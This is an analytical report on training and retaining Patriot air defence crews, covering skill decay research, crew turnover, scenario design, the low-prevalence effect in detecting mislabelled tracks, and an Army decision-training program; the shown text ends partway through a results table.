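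Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Air Force* reports that crews now try to stop a ballistic missile with one interceptor, where they previously fired two to four. This saves ammunition but increases the risk that the missile gets through. If each interceptor had a 70% chance of success, to take an invented figure, two independent shots would have a 91% chance. The change suggests that crews can adapt, though shortages gave them little choice.

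Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine rewrote the Patriot playbook* (2026) cites a New York Times count of 521 ballistic missiles launched at Ukraine in 2026 by early July, of which Ukraine shot down 164, or 31%. This national rate is a poor measure of crew skill because Ukraine was short of interceptors, and even a well-trained crew cannot stop a missile without them.

Other Ukrainians were learning Patriot while the Fort Sill course was still running. Militarnyi's *Germany completes training of the fourth group of Ukrainian Patriot air defense* reports that the operators of the first German-supplied system started training in early February 2023 and finished just before Ukraine received it in April. A second group of about 70 soldiers completed a course of just over six weeks in Germany in December 2023, according to Ukrinform's *Second group of Ukrainian soldiers undergoes training on Patriot system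 in Germany*, and a fourth group began there in August 2024. The need for crews has kept growing because Ukraine had deployed two more systems from Germany by January 2026 (Janes, 2026).

Details of training in 2025 and 2026 are scarce, but the intake seems to have broadened. In ArmyInform's *We move covertly and unnoticed by curious eyes* (2026), a Patriot commander who previously worked on the S-300 and IRIS-T says that 90% of his unit are mobilised citizens. Some may have useful civilian skills, but they probably have less air defence experience than the 65 people sent to Fort Sill. Euromaidan Press' *There are no good hands anymore* (2026) describes overly narrow courses and inconsistent instructors in Ukrainian air defence generally. If Patriot units have the same problems, the Fort Sill group's results are a poor guide to what a short course achieves now.

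### Recognising friendly aircraft

Useful evidence that a crew can recognise a friendly aircraft would come from cases in which the system's label was wrong or the identity uncertain. Shooting down many missiles does not show this ability, because when the label is correct, a crew that trusts it blindly gets the same result as a crew that checks it.

Friendly fire may have caused the loss of a Ukrainian F-16 and the death of its pilot, Oleksii Mes, during a large Russian attack on 26 August 2024. Ukrainska Pravda's *WSJ* (2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal column whose sources blamed a Ukrainian Patriot and said that Link 16, a data network that shows crews where friendly aircraft are, was disabled on the donated Patriots. But two senior US military officials told the New York Times that friendly fire was unlikely, according to Kyiv Independent's *F-16 fighter jet unlikely shot down by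 friendly fire*. Ukraine's State Bureau of Investigation had reached no final conclusion when 112.ua's *F-16 Crash in Ukraine* reported that 11 expert examinations were under way.

Even if a Patriot did hit the aircraft, poor training would be only one possible reason. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that neither Ukrainian fighters nor ground units were using electronic identification in these joint missions. Without it or Link 16, a crew would depend heavily on being told in advance where friendly aircraft would fly, so even an expert could make this mistake.

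The lack of further confirmed cases is not strong evidence of good judgement by crews either. Euromaidan Press reported in 2026 that Ukraine had lost four F-16s since August 2024 and none since June 2025, but commanders may have kept aircraft away from Patriot batteries. Estimating how well crews distinguish friend from foe would require knowing how often friendly aircraft came within range, how often the system mislabelled them and what the crews did next. Ukraine has not published this information, and has good reason to keep it secret during a war.

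The 2023 course probably gave crews little practice at this part of the job. The American command that evaluated them in Poland said more time would have allowed training with live aircraft, among other things.

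## Skill loss, rotation and inexperienced crews

A Patriot crew can become less competent after passing its test. Soldiers forget skills they do not practise, and even those on duty every day may lose the ability to intervene if they spend months only watching the system work. Trained people also move to other jobs and take their knowledge with them. More practice can slow forgetting, but it does not keep experienced soldiers in the control station.

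### How quickly unused skills fade

The gunnery programme of 5-7 ADA, the battalion whose task list Hawley and Mares reproduced, calls air battle skills "highly perishable" but does not say how perishable. The standard source for numbers is a meta-analysis by Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*. They gathered 189 results from 53 articles. In the typical experiment, people learned a task, took a test, went without practice for a while and took the test again. Arthur and colleagues expressed the loss as

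*d* = (average score at the retest − average score just after training) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread. If crews average 180 points after training and 170 some months later, with a standard deviation of 10, *d* is −1. Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect.

| Time without practice | Number of results | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | about 0 |
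| 1–7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

Each row of the table combines different tasks and different people, and some rows contain very few results, so the table does not show how any one person forgets over time. The apparent recovery between the second week and the third month comes from this mix of data, not from anyone regaining skill. Longer gaps did tend to go with larger losses, but the safest conclusion is that losses can be large within weeks.

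A *d* of −1.27 means that, after a year, the average person scored lower than about 90% of people had scored just after training, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. Arthur and colleagues use a rounded figure of −1.4 in their summary, which corresponds to 92%. They mistakenly present this percentile as the share of skill retained, writing that the average participant was performing at less than 92% of the earlier level, which makes the loss sound mild.

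Skill at mental tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, faded more than skill at physical ones (−1.15 against −0.75), and accuracy faded about three times as much as speed (−1.00 against −0.32). Both findings are worrying for air defence, because checking a track's identity is a mental task in which accuracy matters most, while reloading a launcher is largely physical. A crew returning from a long break could still operate the switches quickly but be much worse at deciding when to use them, and an evaluator who only timed the crew might not notice.

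The evidence is less clear on whether people forget checklists faster than continuous tasks. Earlier reviews had concluded that people forget fixed sequences, such as pre-flight checks, sooner than continuous tasks, such as tracking or problem solving. Arthur and colleagues found the opposite, but suspected that their result was misleading because most of the mental tasks in their data were continuous.

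They also found a much larger loss when the retest took place under different conditions from the training (−2.07 against −0.94), though the larger figure is based on only four results. If it holds for Patriot, a crew that trained at home under one set of rules and then deployed under another would lose more skill than the time since training suggests. Graves and colleagues watched two battalions prepare for missions that differed in airspace, likely threats and rules of engagement, so such changes are normal.

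The usual advice for slowing skill loss is to keep practising after the first success, which psychologists call overlearning. Earlier reviewers had ranked it as perhaps the most important influence on retention. Arthur and colleagues found only a weak effect, but just 30 of their results included any information about it. Patriot certification does little to encourage overlearning. Crews often repeat a drill until they have shown that they can do it, and their record shows the same "Go" whether they stop there or practise it another twenty times.

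In the 1998 analysis, 88% of the results came from laboratories. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is much larger, combining 457 reports, but covers only procedural skills that involve some movement. It estimates that people who do not use a skill lose half of their initial gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their initial gain in speed after about 13 months.

By those figures, a crew that did not practise between tests would lose close to half of its gain in accuracy in the 180 days before it had to repeat the Army's Table VIII, and more than half in the year between Table XII tests. This is a rough warning rather than a prediction, because real crews practise between tests and operating the console depends only partly on movement.

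No published study appears to have retested air defence operators after a measured break. The nearest evidence is a RAND study of Patriot operators that predates most of the events in this account. Orvis, Childress and Polich (1992), in *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System*, found that scores on the military's aptitude test affected performance most consistently, followed by the experience of the operator and the unit. Moving up one category on the test improved performance at least as much as a year of experience or frequent training. That is a reason to select operators carefully, but it does not show that higher-scoring operators forget more slowly.

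### Losing skill while on duty

A soldier may spend six months on alert in a Patriot cabin without making a difficult decision, if the software handles every track correctly and nothing hostile comes near. On paper, the soldier has still gained half a year of experience.

Hawley compares the effect to that on airline pilots, who can lose basic proficiency when they rely too heavily on automated flight controls. In 2006, Hawley and colleagues attributed the damage to badly implemented automation combined with training that does not make up for it, rather than to automation by itself.

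Fighter pilots face a similar problem. In *Examining Operational Skill Decay* (2011), a study of F-16 pilots, Holt, Schreiber and colleagues point out that pilots on an operational tour may fly one uneventful patrol after another, whereas peacetime training missions make them use their skills. Pilots can therefore return from a long, quiet tour less proficient than when they left. The comparison is imperfect because a Patriot operator on a quiet shift has even less to do than a pilot on patrol, who still has to fly the aircraft. This suggests that the operator's skill loss could be worse.

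Time deployed may be a poor measure of a crew's experience. A battery back from a year of uneventful alert duty might need more refresher training than one that spent the year at home fighting simulated battles. Practising during the deployment would be better than retraining afterwards, but someone has to stay on watch. With the minimum of two certified crews on twelve-hour shifts, neither has much time or energy left to train. A third crew would make practice possible, which may be a stronger reason to have one than the shorter shifts it would allow.

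### Who sits at the console

The people in the cabin are often near the start of their careers. The control officers Graves and colleagues observed were all lieutenants. The assistant they observed was a private of the second-lowest enlisted rank who did the job routinely. The communications operators were specialists and privates first class, both ranks below sergeant.

Drzymala and colleagues give the best public figures on experience, from their interviews with 29 Patriot soldiers:

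| Group interviewed | Number | Average Patriot experience |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 15 | 2.9 years |
| Evaluators | 4 | 10.2 years |
| Trainers | 8 | 13.0 years |

Another two trainers, whom the researchers asked only about how an air battle runs, averaged 6.5 years. The sample is small and not random. It also makes operators look somewhat less experienced than they are, because soldiers who had both operated and trained were interviewed only as trainers. However, the 2.9 years count all time with Patriot, which could include other jobs in the battery.

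Even so, a ten-year gap in experience between operators and their instructors is hard to justify. Instructors should know more than their students, but these operators will have to decide whether to fire.

The way the Army fills posts explains much of this. According to Graves and colleagues, a soldier's job within a Patriot unit depends on vacancies, the commander's priorities, aptitude, experience, career requirements and the soldier's own preferences. Because experience is only one of these factors, a battery short of sergeants may have to fill the assistant's seat with a less experienced soldier.

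Promotion then takes people out of the cabin. A lieutenant who becomes a captain would normally have to give up the control officer's post. The Army recruits its warrant officers from sergeants like the assistants, so an assistant who becomes very good at the work is a strong candidate to leave it. Some return to a console as warrant officers. Among the soldiers Drzymala and colleagues interviewed, however, all the warrant officers were trainers or evaluators, though a few also held operating posts, and all the control officers in the operator group were commissioned officers.

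Hawley and colleagues listed these job progression practices as one of three main obstacles to developing adaptive crews, along with the quality of training and soldiers' motivation to develop as professionals. Eleven years later, Hawley wrote that operators still did not stay in hands-on air battle jobs long enough to become truly proficient.

Hawley also claims that after the 1991 Gulf War the Army reduced both the experience of its Patriot crews and the amount of training they received. He says the Army had become complacent because it was too pleased with Patriot's automatic mode. He gives no before-and-after figures, so the size of the cut is unknown. Other parts of the Army also lost experienced people as the force shrank in the 1990s, so the reduction may have had as much to do with budgets as with faith in the software. Whatever the cause, if Hawley is right, the crews responsible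 for catching the software's errors became less able to do so.

### How long a crew stays together

Even a well-trained crew does not last long if its members keep leaving. Suppose that each of the three leaves at random, after 18 months on average. The 18 months is an invented figure, since the Army does not seem to publish how long people stay in a particular crew. The chance that one member is still there *t* months after certification is exp(−*t*/18). For all three, the chances multiply:

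exp(−*t*/18) × exp(−*t*/18) × exp(−*t*/18) = exp(−*t*/6)

The chance that a crew is still intact is exp(−1), or about 37%, after six months and exp(−2), or about 14%, after a year. The chance that both of a battery's required crews are intact after six months is also only about 14%. When three people each stay for an average of 18 months, the first departure comes after an average of six, so these figures don't require anybody to leave unusually early.

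Real departures are less random, because the Army posts people on a schedule, but a schedule does not necessarily keep crews together. Suppose everybody serves exactly 18 months in a crew, but the three members arrived at unrelated times. On the day they certify, each has between 0 and 18 months left. The chance that a given member has more than six months left is 12/18, or 2/3, so the chance that all three do is (2/3)³, or about 30%.

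The sample form in the 5-7 ADA papers shows how far apart crew members could arrive. Its illustrative crew has a communications operator who arrived in October 1993, a lieutenant who arrived in March 1994 and a sergeant who arrived that April. If they had all served tours of equal length, their departures would also have been spread over more than five months.

If the three arrived together and passed Table VIII six months later, they would have a full year as a certified crew before anyone left. So a commander could make crews last longer, without extending anyone's tour, by grouping people who are due to leave at about the same time. But the whole crew would then leave at once, and the battery would need a trained replacement crew ready that day.

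### Keeping experience in the cabin

The Army's main remedy is recertification, which forces crews to practise. It works better against forgetting than against turnover, because a crew with a new member may be certified again and still have less experience than the previous crew. It also refreshes mainly the skills that are tested, and the test may not include a case where the system mislabels an object.

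Longer tours would keep crews together longer and give the Army more use of each person it trained. If the average time in a crew rose from 18 months to 36, the chance that a crew was intact after six months would rise from 37% to exp(−0.5), or about 61%. A soldier who takes the full 180 days to pass Table VIII uses up a third of an 18-month stay, but only a sixth of a 36-month one. However, officers need to hold a variety of jobs to advance, so an extra year and a half in the same cabin might hurt a lieutenant's career.

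Putting warrant officers at the console would add experience fastest, because the Army already has them. Several whom Graves and colleagues interviewed had served as control officers. But warrant officers also train units, evaluate them and keep standards uniform. With twelve-hour shifts, a battery would need at least two to keep one always at the console, and they couldn't teach lieutenants while on shift. It might make more sense to place them in the cabin during difficult periods, or beside new crews, than to have them replace lieutenants.

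### Training people to work in any crew

If the Army cannot keep crews together, it can try to train soldiers to work better with unfamiliar crewmates. Airlines developed crew resource management for this purpose in the 1980s. Minor faults had led to fatal crashes because competent pilots failed to communicate, share the work or keep track of what was happening. In a typical course, crews learn a set of behaviours, study real accidents and practise in a simulated mission.

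*Enhancing U.S. Army Aircrew Coordination Training* (Katz and Grubb, 2003) describes the kind of accident that this training is meant to prevent. A Black Hawk helicopter took off into a dust cloud at night with a highly respected instructor pilot at the controls. The other pilot and both crew chiefs sensed that the aircraft was turning left, but none of them spoke because they didn't want to question the instructor. The turn put the wind behind the helicopter, which failed to climb out of the dust. It hit the ground and rolled over.

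A private in a Patriot cabin might keep quiet in the same way beside an officer. Misunderstandings may also arise between two levels of command, as in Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown. Someone trained to question an ambiguous order might have asked what the tactical director meant by "ready". Drzymala and colleagues list crew resource management as one of the six key skills for supervising Patriot.

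The Army tested its own version for helicopter crews in 1992. Crews flew two simulator missions of similar difficulty, one before the course and one after. Katz and Grubb report that overall mission effectiveness rose by 20% and crashes fell by 43%. Evaluators also rated the crews on 13 behaviours, and 12 improved by more than chance would explain. Katz and Grubb mention no comparison group that flew both missions without taking the course, so some of the improvement may have come from practice in the simulator.

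The more important question for Patriot is whether such training can replace stable crews. Army aviation had tried keeping the same people together, a policy called battle rostering. Hawley and Mares cite a 1995 Army study of Apache attack helicopter crews, by Grubb and others, as showing that coordination training gave results equivalent to keeping the same crews together over time. In an article that year combining three studies of military aviators, Leedom and Simon found that standardised training in specific behaviours produced better coordination and performance than battle rostering did.

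Keeping crews together may still help, despite both results. Leedom and Simon compared training with familiarity across separate studies, two on training and one on familiarity. The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Grubb worked for the company that the Army had hired to develop the course, and helped to run both its 1992 test and the 1995 study. Hawley and Mares conclude from the evidence that thorough individual training plus teamwork training can compensate "somewhat" when a unit cannot keep its crews together. They would still prefer intact crews for developing adaptive skill.

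Helicopter crews are also a limited guide to Patriot crews, because a pilot who speaks up about a left turn has felt the aircraft turn. A Patriot assistant has to notice that a track is doubtful before speaking up about it. Teamwork training does not teach anyone what a false track looks like, so three inexperienced people who communicate well may still agree on the wrong answer.

The benefits of the Army's crew resource management training also seem to have faded. The Army had given it to all its aviators by the mid-1990s, but only once, as eight hours in a classroom. The instructors had four hours of preparation and no examination. Katz and Grubb report that the rate of the most serious accidents fell by half after the training began and rose again when the Army stopped emphasising it. They acknowledge other possible causes, including turnover as the force shrank and declining experience.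 If Patriot units adopted the training, they would probably have to keep repeating it, as with any other perishable skill.

### Deployment and staffing in 2025 and 2026

Demand for air defence has increased the pressure on the people who provide it. Army leaders have acknowledged the strain on air defence soldiers, according to Task & Purpose's 2026 report on the Army's new repair job for Patriot and THAAD. Colonel Angela Chipman, the personnel officer, described the force as "constantly on the go". The Army presents the new job as a step towards a single career field that combines the separate skills of operators and maintainers.

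According to a commentary in Small Wars Journal, merging specialities could make things worse. It describes burnout as already a serious concern among air defenders, before the Army adds new expectations, and calls for recruitment and retention incentives that reflect how critical the job is. These claims are opinion rather than survey findings. Wider duties would plausibly tire people and leave them less time at the console, though specialist repairers could also take over some of the operators' work.

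Some evidence from the war with Iran points the other way. In an interview with TWZ, a retired Patriot battalion commander judged that the systems and their crews were performing well against Iranian barrages, and credited decades of Army rehearsal. An operator with three years' experience missed most of that rehearsal, so if young crews did perform well, the Army has managed to pass on much of what it learned, at least for stopping missiles.

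The U.S. Army has seen turnover and lack of practice undermine other air defence units. Its article *Maintaining Air Superiority* describes brigades that consistently arrive for exercises at the Army's training centre in Germany with uncertified teams for the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. Many of the soldiers have hardly handled the weapon, because their units treat Stinger work as an additional duty. The article recommends a dedicated air defence team that commanders protect from competing tasks, so that the unit keeps its knowledge when individuals move on. Patriot crews are full-time specialists and start from a much better position, but they depend on the same personnel system.

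Outsiders cannot easily judge how badly the strain affects Patriot crews, because the Army does not appear to publish how many console posts are vacant, how long operators stay in the job, or how many re-enlist after a deployment. Those numbers matter more than usual after a war. The crews who fought Iranian missiles have experience that no simulator could have given them, and the Army will lose it from the control stations if those crews leave the service or move to other jobs.

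## Simulators, scenario design and preparation for rare events

Few Patriot crews ever face a real attack, so they learn to fight mostly in simulated air battles, which is why Hawley and Mares call the scenario "most of the curriculum". They define training as practice at the job with feedback, and warn that a simulator provides only a place to practise. What a crew learns depends on what the scenario's writer puts into the battle and on the feedback the crew gets afterwards.

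### Building a scenario

Hawley and Mares describe a design cycle adapted from research on training Navy teams. It starts with a job and task analysis, which breaks down everything the job requires. The scenario writer turns this into a list of skills, and the skills into learning objectives. Each objective then needs an event in the simulated battle that makes the crew use the skill.

The scenario writer next chooses measures and standards. A measure describes an action precisely enough for an evaluator to tell whether the crew did it, and a standard sets how well they must do it. After the simulated battle, evaluators work out why the crew fell short, explain the reasons to them, and ideally let them retry that part immediately.

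Suppose the Army wants crews to catch the error when the software labels a friendly aircraft an anti-radiation missile, as it did with the Tornado in 2003. A hypothetical task analysis would divide the job into noticing that the track doesn't behave like a missile, ordering a hold, checking the track's speed, and asking the battalion which aircraft are due back.

The battle opens with ten minutes of ordinary traffic and one real missile, which the software labels correctly. A strike aircraft then returns on its published route with broken identification equipment. At 15 kilometres it descends towards its base, flying straight at the battery, and the software labels it a missile. The crew's main clue is the speed on the screen, 250 metres a second. At that speed the aircraft needs 60 seconds to reach the battery, while a missile at 750 metres a second would need 20. The person playing the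 battalion headquarters knows that two aircraft are due back, but tells the crew only if it asks.

| Event | What the crew should do | Measure | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missile label appears | Order a hold | Time from label to hold | 15 seconds or less |
| The speed does not fit the label | Check the speed | Somebody reads it aloud | Before any decision to fire |
| The aircraft does not answer the electronic challenge | Ask the battalion about returning aircraft | A call on the voice network | Within 30 seconds |
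| The aircraft turns towards its runway | Correct the label and report the error | New label and report in the log | Within 60 seconds, with no launch |
| A real anti-radiation missile appears later | Fire | Time of launch | While an interception is still possible |

Without the last event, a crew could pass by never firing. The scenario also needs a standard for the whole battle, since a crew might do everything in the table and still let a ballistic missile through elsewhere on the screen.

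Most of these measures record what the crew did before deciding. Drzymala and colleagues recommended standard measures of this kind for supervisory skills, to supplement the usual ones, such as whether the crew destroyed a missile or avoided friendly fire. If evaluators scored only the result, a crew that was too busy to notice the aircraft would get the same credit as one that recognised it. But thinking is hard to observe, and some of the Patriot soldiers whom Drzymala's team interviewed said that evaluators saw situation awareness directly, while others said that evaluators could only infer it. Asking crews to read the speed aloud would give the evaluator something to record.

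If the crew shoots down the aircraft, the after-action review has to establish why. The crew may not have checked the speed, may have checked it without knowing how fast a missile flies, or may have asked the battalion and got no answer. Each cause calls for a different lesson. Hawley and Mares insist that a review explain why an action was right or wrong, because a replay of events does not correct a crew's understanding of the system. They credit much of the success of the Army's large combat training centres to such reviews, but air defence units did not routinely train there.

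### Consoles and table-top trainers

The Army can run a scenario on the crew's real equipment or on separate computers. The first method, called embedded simulation, uses software to put invented tracks on the operational consoles, so soldiers train with the switches and screens they would use in war. However, a crew normally cannot use a console for air defence while training on it.

The Reconfigurable Table Top Trainer (RT3) simulates air battles on computers outside the cabin. Graves and colleagues found two civilian specialists at the Air Defense School who maintained its software and built customised training packages for units. These packages help because battery trainers often have to write lessons alone and without preparation.

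A simulator can also record what each operator does. *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994) described an Army project to build an air defence simulator on an ordinary personal computer. Researchers would be able to change how much of the work the software did, rearrange the displays and choose which measures of operator performance to record. Hawley also planned to embed an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, which could control the simulated aircraft and support training. The simulator was mainly for research, because few facilities could test what role an operator should have in an automated system. Its recording function would have been just as useful to trainers, as Patriot evaluators were still writing their results on paper fourteen years later.

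Simulators for the new Integrated Battle Command System will also have to reproduce two radars that give conflicting data about the same object, or a track that incorrectly combines data from several sensors.

### The evaluations before deployment

The most demanding simulated battles that outsiders have described are those of the Standardized Patriot Evaluation and Assessment Reporting (SPEAR) team, which evaluates Patriot battalions before they go overseas. The team belongs to the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command at Fort Bliss. It has a small permanent staff and borrows senior warrant officers and sergeants from the command's battalions. Contractors, all retired Patriot warrant officers or sergeants, run the simulation.

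Graves and colleagues watched two of these events, each for a battalion with a different mission. The battalion's command centre took part along with crews from at least three batteries. There were three or four battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes. An event could take up to two weeks, sometimes with a break in the middle for the unit to practise what it had done badly.

The team built each battle around the coming mission, using the region's terrain, airspace, rules of engagement and likely enemy weapons, as well as the aircraft of allied forces there. Some battles included broken equipment or lost communications, and in others the crews wore chemical protective suits. Role players acted as higher headquarters over the radio, so crews had to ask for information and permission as they would on duty.

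Observers sat in the cabins, watched the simulation terminals, listened to the radio and read recorded messages. If an observer wanted to test something specific, the simulation operators could add a new situation at short notice. The operators also reacted to what crews said on the radio. A review followed every battle, sometimes with an observer leading one crew's discussion and sometimes with everybody present. In the next battles, crews returned to the problems identified in the review.

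Most elements of the design cycle are present, including prompt feedback and another chance to practise. Changing battles as they unfold also prevents crews from following a script they already know. But it makes results harder to compare, because two crews may face different problems at the same official difficulty. A fairer test would keep a few events identical for every crew and vary the rest.

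The team prepares units for the worst case, an intense attack, which is a sensible priority for a missile defence unit about to deploy. This focus helps explain why the researchers saw so few situations that required judgement about a doubtful track, since a crew fighting off a heavy raid mostly has to work fast and in the right order.

### When crews learn the script

According to Hawley and Mares, a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because the trainees recognise it and start to "game" it, playing to beat the scenario instead of learning from it. The number comes from their experience, not an experiment, but it gives an idea of the workload. A crew that fights four battles a week during its 39-week certification programme fights 156 in total and, at three uses per scenario, needs 52 different scenarios.

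Few battery trainers could write that many scenarios. They could create more by changing the direction of an attack or the order of events, but crews may still recognise the central trick. For example, if crews have learned to expect a mislabelled aircraft returning from the north-east, moving it to the west teaches them to look there too.

Good feedback also includes repetition. Hawley and Mares want crews to repeat the parts they did badly until they do them acceptably. A crew can repeat a practice battle as often as it likes without conflicting with their three-use limit, as long as trainers test it on a battle it hasn't seen.

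The Defense Science Board's "unbriefed surprises" lose their effect in the same way, and Hawley and Mares warn against letting trainees believe they have seen everything that can go wrong. Scenario writers can reduce this risk by varying the cause of the error as well as its details. They also need to include some battles without a surprise, because a crew that expects one in every exercise will wait for it.

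### Busy battles and quiet shifts

Even a new scenario can misrepresent the job by being too eventful. A shift overseas lasts 12 to 24 hours, while four 45-minute simulated battles, separated by reviews, add up to three hours of nearly constant activity. The crew also knows when each battle starts and that something will happen in it.

Soldiers told Drzymala and colleagues that repeated exercises with many targets and interruptions helped them avoid fixating on one piece of information. Staying alert through ten uneventful hours is a different skill, and soldiers seldom have to do it before they deploy.

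A trainer could run a realistic shift in a simulator, with eleven hours of ordinary traffic and one mislabelled aircraft that appears without warning. This would test vigilance far better than another busy battle, but it would occupy the crew, the equipment and at least one observer for a whole day to produce a single result. If the crew missed the aircraft, the trainer would not know whether they would miss the next one. Units with little training time will understandably prefer to spend the day on four battles and four reviews, but they should not take good scores in those battles as evidence that a crew will stay alert during a quiet night shift.

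### Missing what is rare

The difference between training and duty may also change what operators notice. Studies of visual search, the task of finding an object among others, have shown that people miss a target more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the standard demonstration, an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the displays did.

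Expertise does not remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* suggests that danger doesn't remove it either, at least in driving, where the scene moves and people have very little time to respond. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of trials from a smartphone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. In air defence, a friendly aircraft labelled as a missile would be one of those items, because missile alarms are already rare and few of them would be for friendly aircraft.

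Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. In still pictures, it is partly because people stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. A radar display keeps moving, and *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* concludes that in moving displays people instead need stronger evidence before they treat something as a target. This is closer to a Patriot operator's problem, since the operator has usually seen the track and has to decide whether to doubt its label. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) give a simpler explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tested 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials.

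The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If operators have become too hard to convince, they need more practice with wrong labels. If their minds are wandering, shorter shifts may help more than any scenario.

Nobody appears to have published a test of the prevalence effect with air defence crews. Fox, Stephenson and colleagues come close in *Predictors of Human Efficiency in Radar Detection Tasks*. They studied a task like that of the Navy's Aegis operators, but focused on the strain of following several hostile targets at once. Older vigilance research applies only partly to air defence. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, people in those experiments watched for signals that appeared briefly and vanished, whereas a radiologist's image stays until the radiologist moves on. A Patriot track falls between the two, since it may stay on the screen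 for a minute but not for as long as the operator would like.

If the effect does apply, it is especially harmful here, because wrong labels can be rare overall and still make up a large share of the missile alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software labels one aircraft in 10,000 a missile and labels every real missile correctly:

share of missile labels that are wrong = mislabelled aircraft ÷ (mislabelled aircraft + real missiles)

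Suppose the software labels every missile correctly but mislabels one aircraft in 10,000 as a missile. In an exercise with 10,000 aircraft and 99 missiles, one missile label in 100 would be wrong. On a quiet day of war with 10,000 aircraft and one missile, one in two would be wrong. A crew that learned to trust missile labels in the exercise would trust them far too much on the quiet day, and seeing thousands of aircraft labelled correctly would give it no reason to trust them less.

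Temporarily making rare targets more common seems to help people find them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies, including adding a second searcher and forcing people to answer more slowly. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. For a Patriot crew, such a false alarm means doubting a correct label, which could let a missile through.

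A short session full of mislabelled tracks before each shift would be the closest equivalent. Adding invented tracks during the shift is less attractive. In breast cancer screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases did not improve detection compared with having each image screened twice. On a live Patriot console, invented tracks could also do harm. False tracks helped cause the second shootdown of 2003, and a crew that knows some missiles on its screen are tests may hesitate over a real one.

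### The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer

The most thoroughly documented attempt to give crews more practice making decisions is the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer, a desktop program that Graves and colleagues built and tested for the Army Research Institute. They had found that real decisions came up about once in every two simulated battles. Their program presents one decision after another and leaves out most of the procedure in between.

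To find suitable problems, the researchers asked 26 experts at the Air Defense School which situations force a crew to think. The answers fell into nine types. Several are about priorities, such as deciding which launcher to reload first during an attack or which of many aircraft is the greatest threat. Others involve doubt about what a track is, such as when it has been wrongly classified or when the crew is ordered to engage a track where friendly and enemy aircraft have merged on the screen.

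The program is unclassified. The scenario is set on a map of the south-eastern United States, where a Patriot battery protects the troops of an American task force sent to help an ally. The enemy has Cold War weapons because their performance is public. Learners see a series of still radar pictures and a page of data under five headings that soldiers know from Army planning: mission, enemy, terrain, troops and time. They don't operate any Patriot switches.

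The first of the five modules has three decisions, and an expert explains the preferred answer after each. The second is harder and lets learners reconsider a poor choice. In the last three, learners make several decisions before they get direct feedback. A choice far from the experts' leads to disaster in the story, after which the learner can go back and choose again.

The problems have no answer that is simply correct, so the program compares each learner with a panel of four Patriot experts. Typically, both choose three actions from a list and rank them. An action left unranked counts as fourth. The program then calculates

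score = sum of (learner's rank − experts' rank)² over all the actions

In the researchers' example, the experts rank action A first, C second and E third, and leave out B and D. A learner who chooses A, C and then D misplaces D and E by one place each, which gives a score of 2. The worst possible score is 26, so this learner's score is 8% of the maximum. Anything under 20% counts as "similar" to the experts, 20% to 49% as "related", and 50% or more as "dissimilar".

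This is a practical way to grade judgement, but it measures agreement with four people, so a learner with a good reason to differ still loses points. One of the four had recently finished the basic warrant officer course, and the panel disagreed in discussion before settling on an answer. In the trial, some soldiers argued with the experts' reasoning, and one said that their battery's procedures called for something else. Graves and colleagues suggest using such disagreements to start a discussion with an instructor, which is probably the best use of the scores.

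Twenty soldiers of the 108th Air Defense Artillery Brigade tried the program at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. Sixteen were enlisted operators, mostly tactical control assistants, and four were warrant officers. More than half had been in their current assignment for six months or less. No commissioned officers took part, although new tactical control officers were half of the intended audience. The soldiers spent an average of two hours and 13 minutes on the five modules.

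The soldiers scored 76% on the first module, 64% on the second, and 53%, 42% and 48% on the last three. The lower scores show that the later problems were harder, but they don't measure learning, because the soldiers never took a second test of the same difficulty. They generally liked the program. Eighteen of the 20 called the scenarios realistic and 15 called them challenging, while eight found them frustrating.

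In the first problem, which resembles the errors of 2003, the system has labelled an anomalous track a ballistic missile. Fourteen of the 20 soldiers put the track on hold, 14 reported the anomaly, and only one set the track for automatic engagement. That is encouraging for soldiers who had been accused of blind trust. But the program had paused the battle, displayed the data and prompted them for a decision, so they didn't have to notice the problem themselves or solve it within a minute.

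### What the soldiers' ratings are worth

The study's main result is based on usable answers from 18 soldiers, who rated their own skill in 11 areas from 0 (no experience) to 7 (able to train others).

| Area | Before | After | Change | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting work priorities | 3.94 | 4.89 | +0.95 | Yes |
| Setting priorities for engaging tracks | 4.28 | 5.06 | +0.78 | Yes |
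| Anticipating what hostile aircraft intend | 4.44 | 5.22 | +0.78 | Yes |
| Reviewing and changing priorities | 3.94 | 4.67 | +0.73 | Yes |
| Anticipating missile launches by aircraft | 4.78 | 5.33 | +0.55 | Yes |
| Anticipating that a track will split | 4.72 | 5.22 | +0.50 | Yes |
| Countering a wrong classification | 3.72 | 4.33 | +0.61 | No |
| Anticipating a need to change settings | 4.00 | 4.56 | +0.56 | No |
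| Anticipating the course of an attack | 4.28 | 4.83 | +0.55 | No |
| Anticipating jamming | 4.56 | 5.06 | +0.50 | No |
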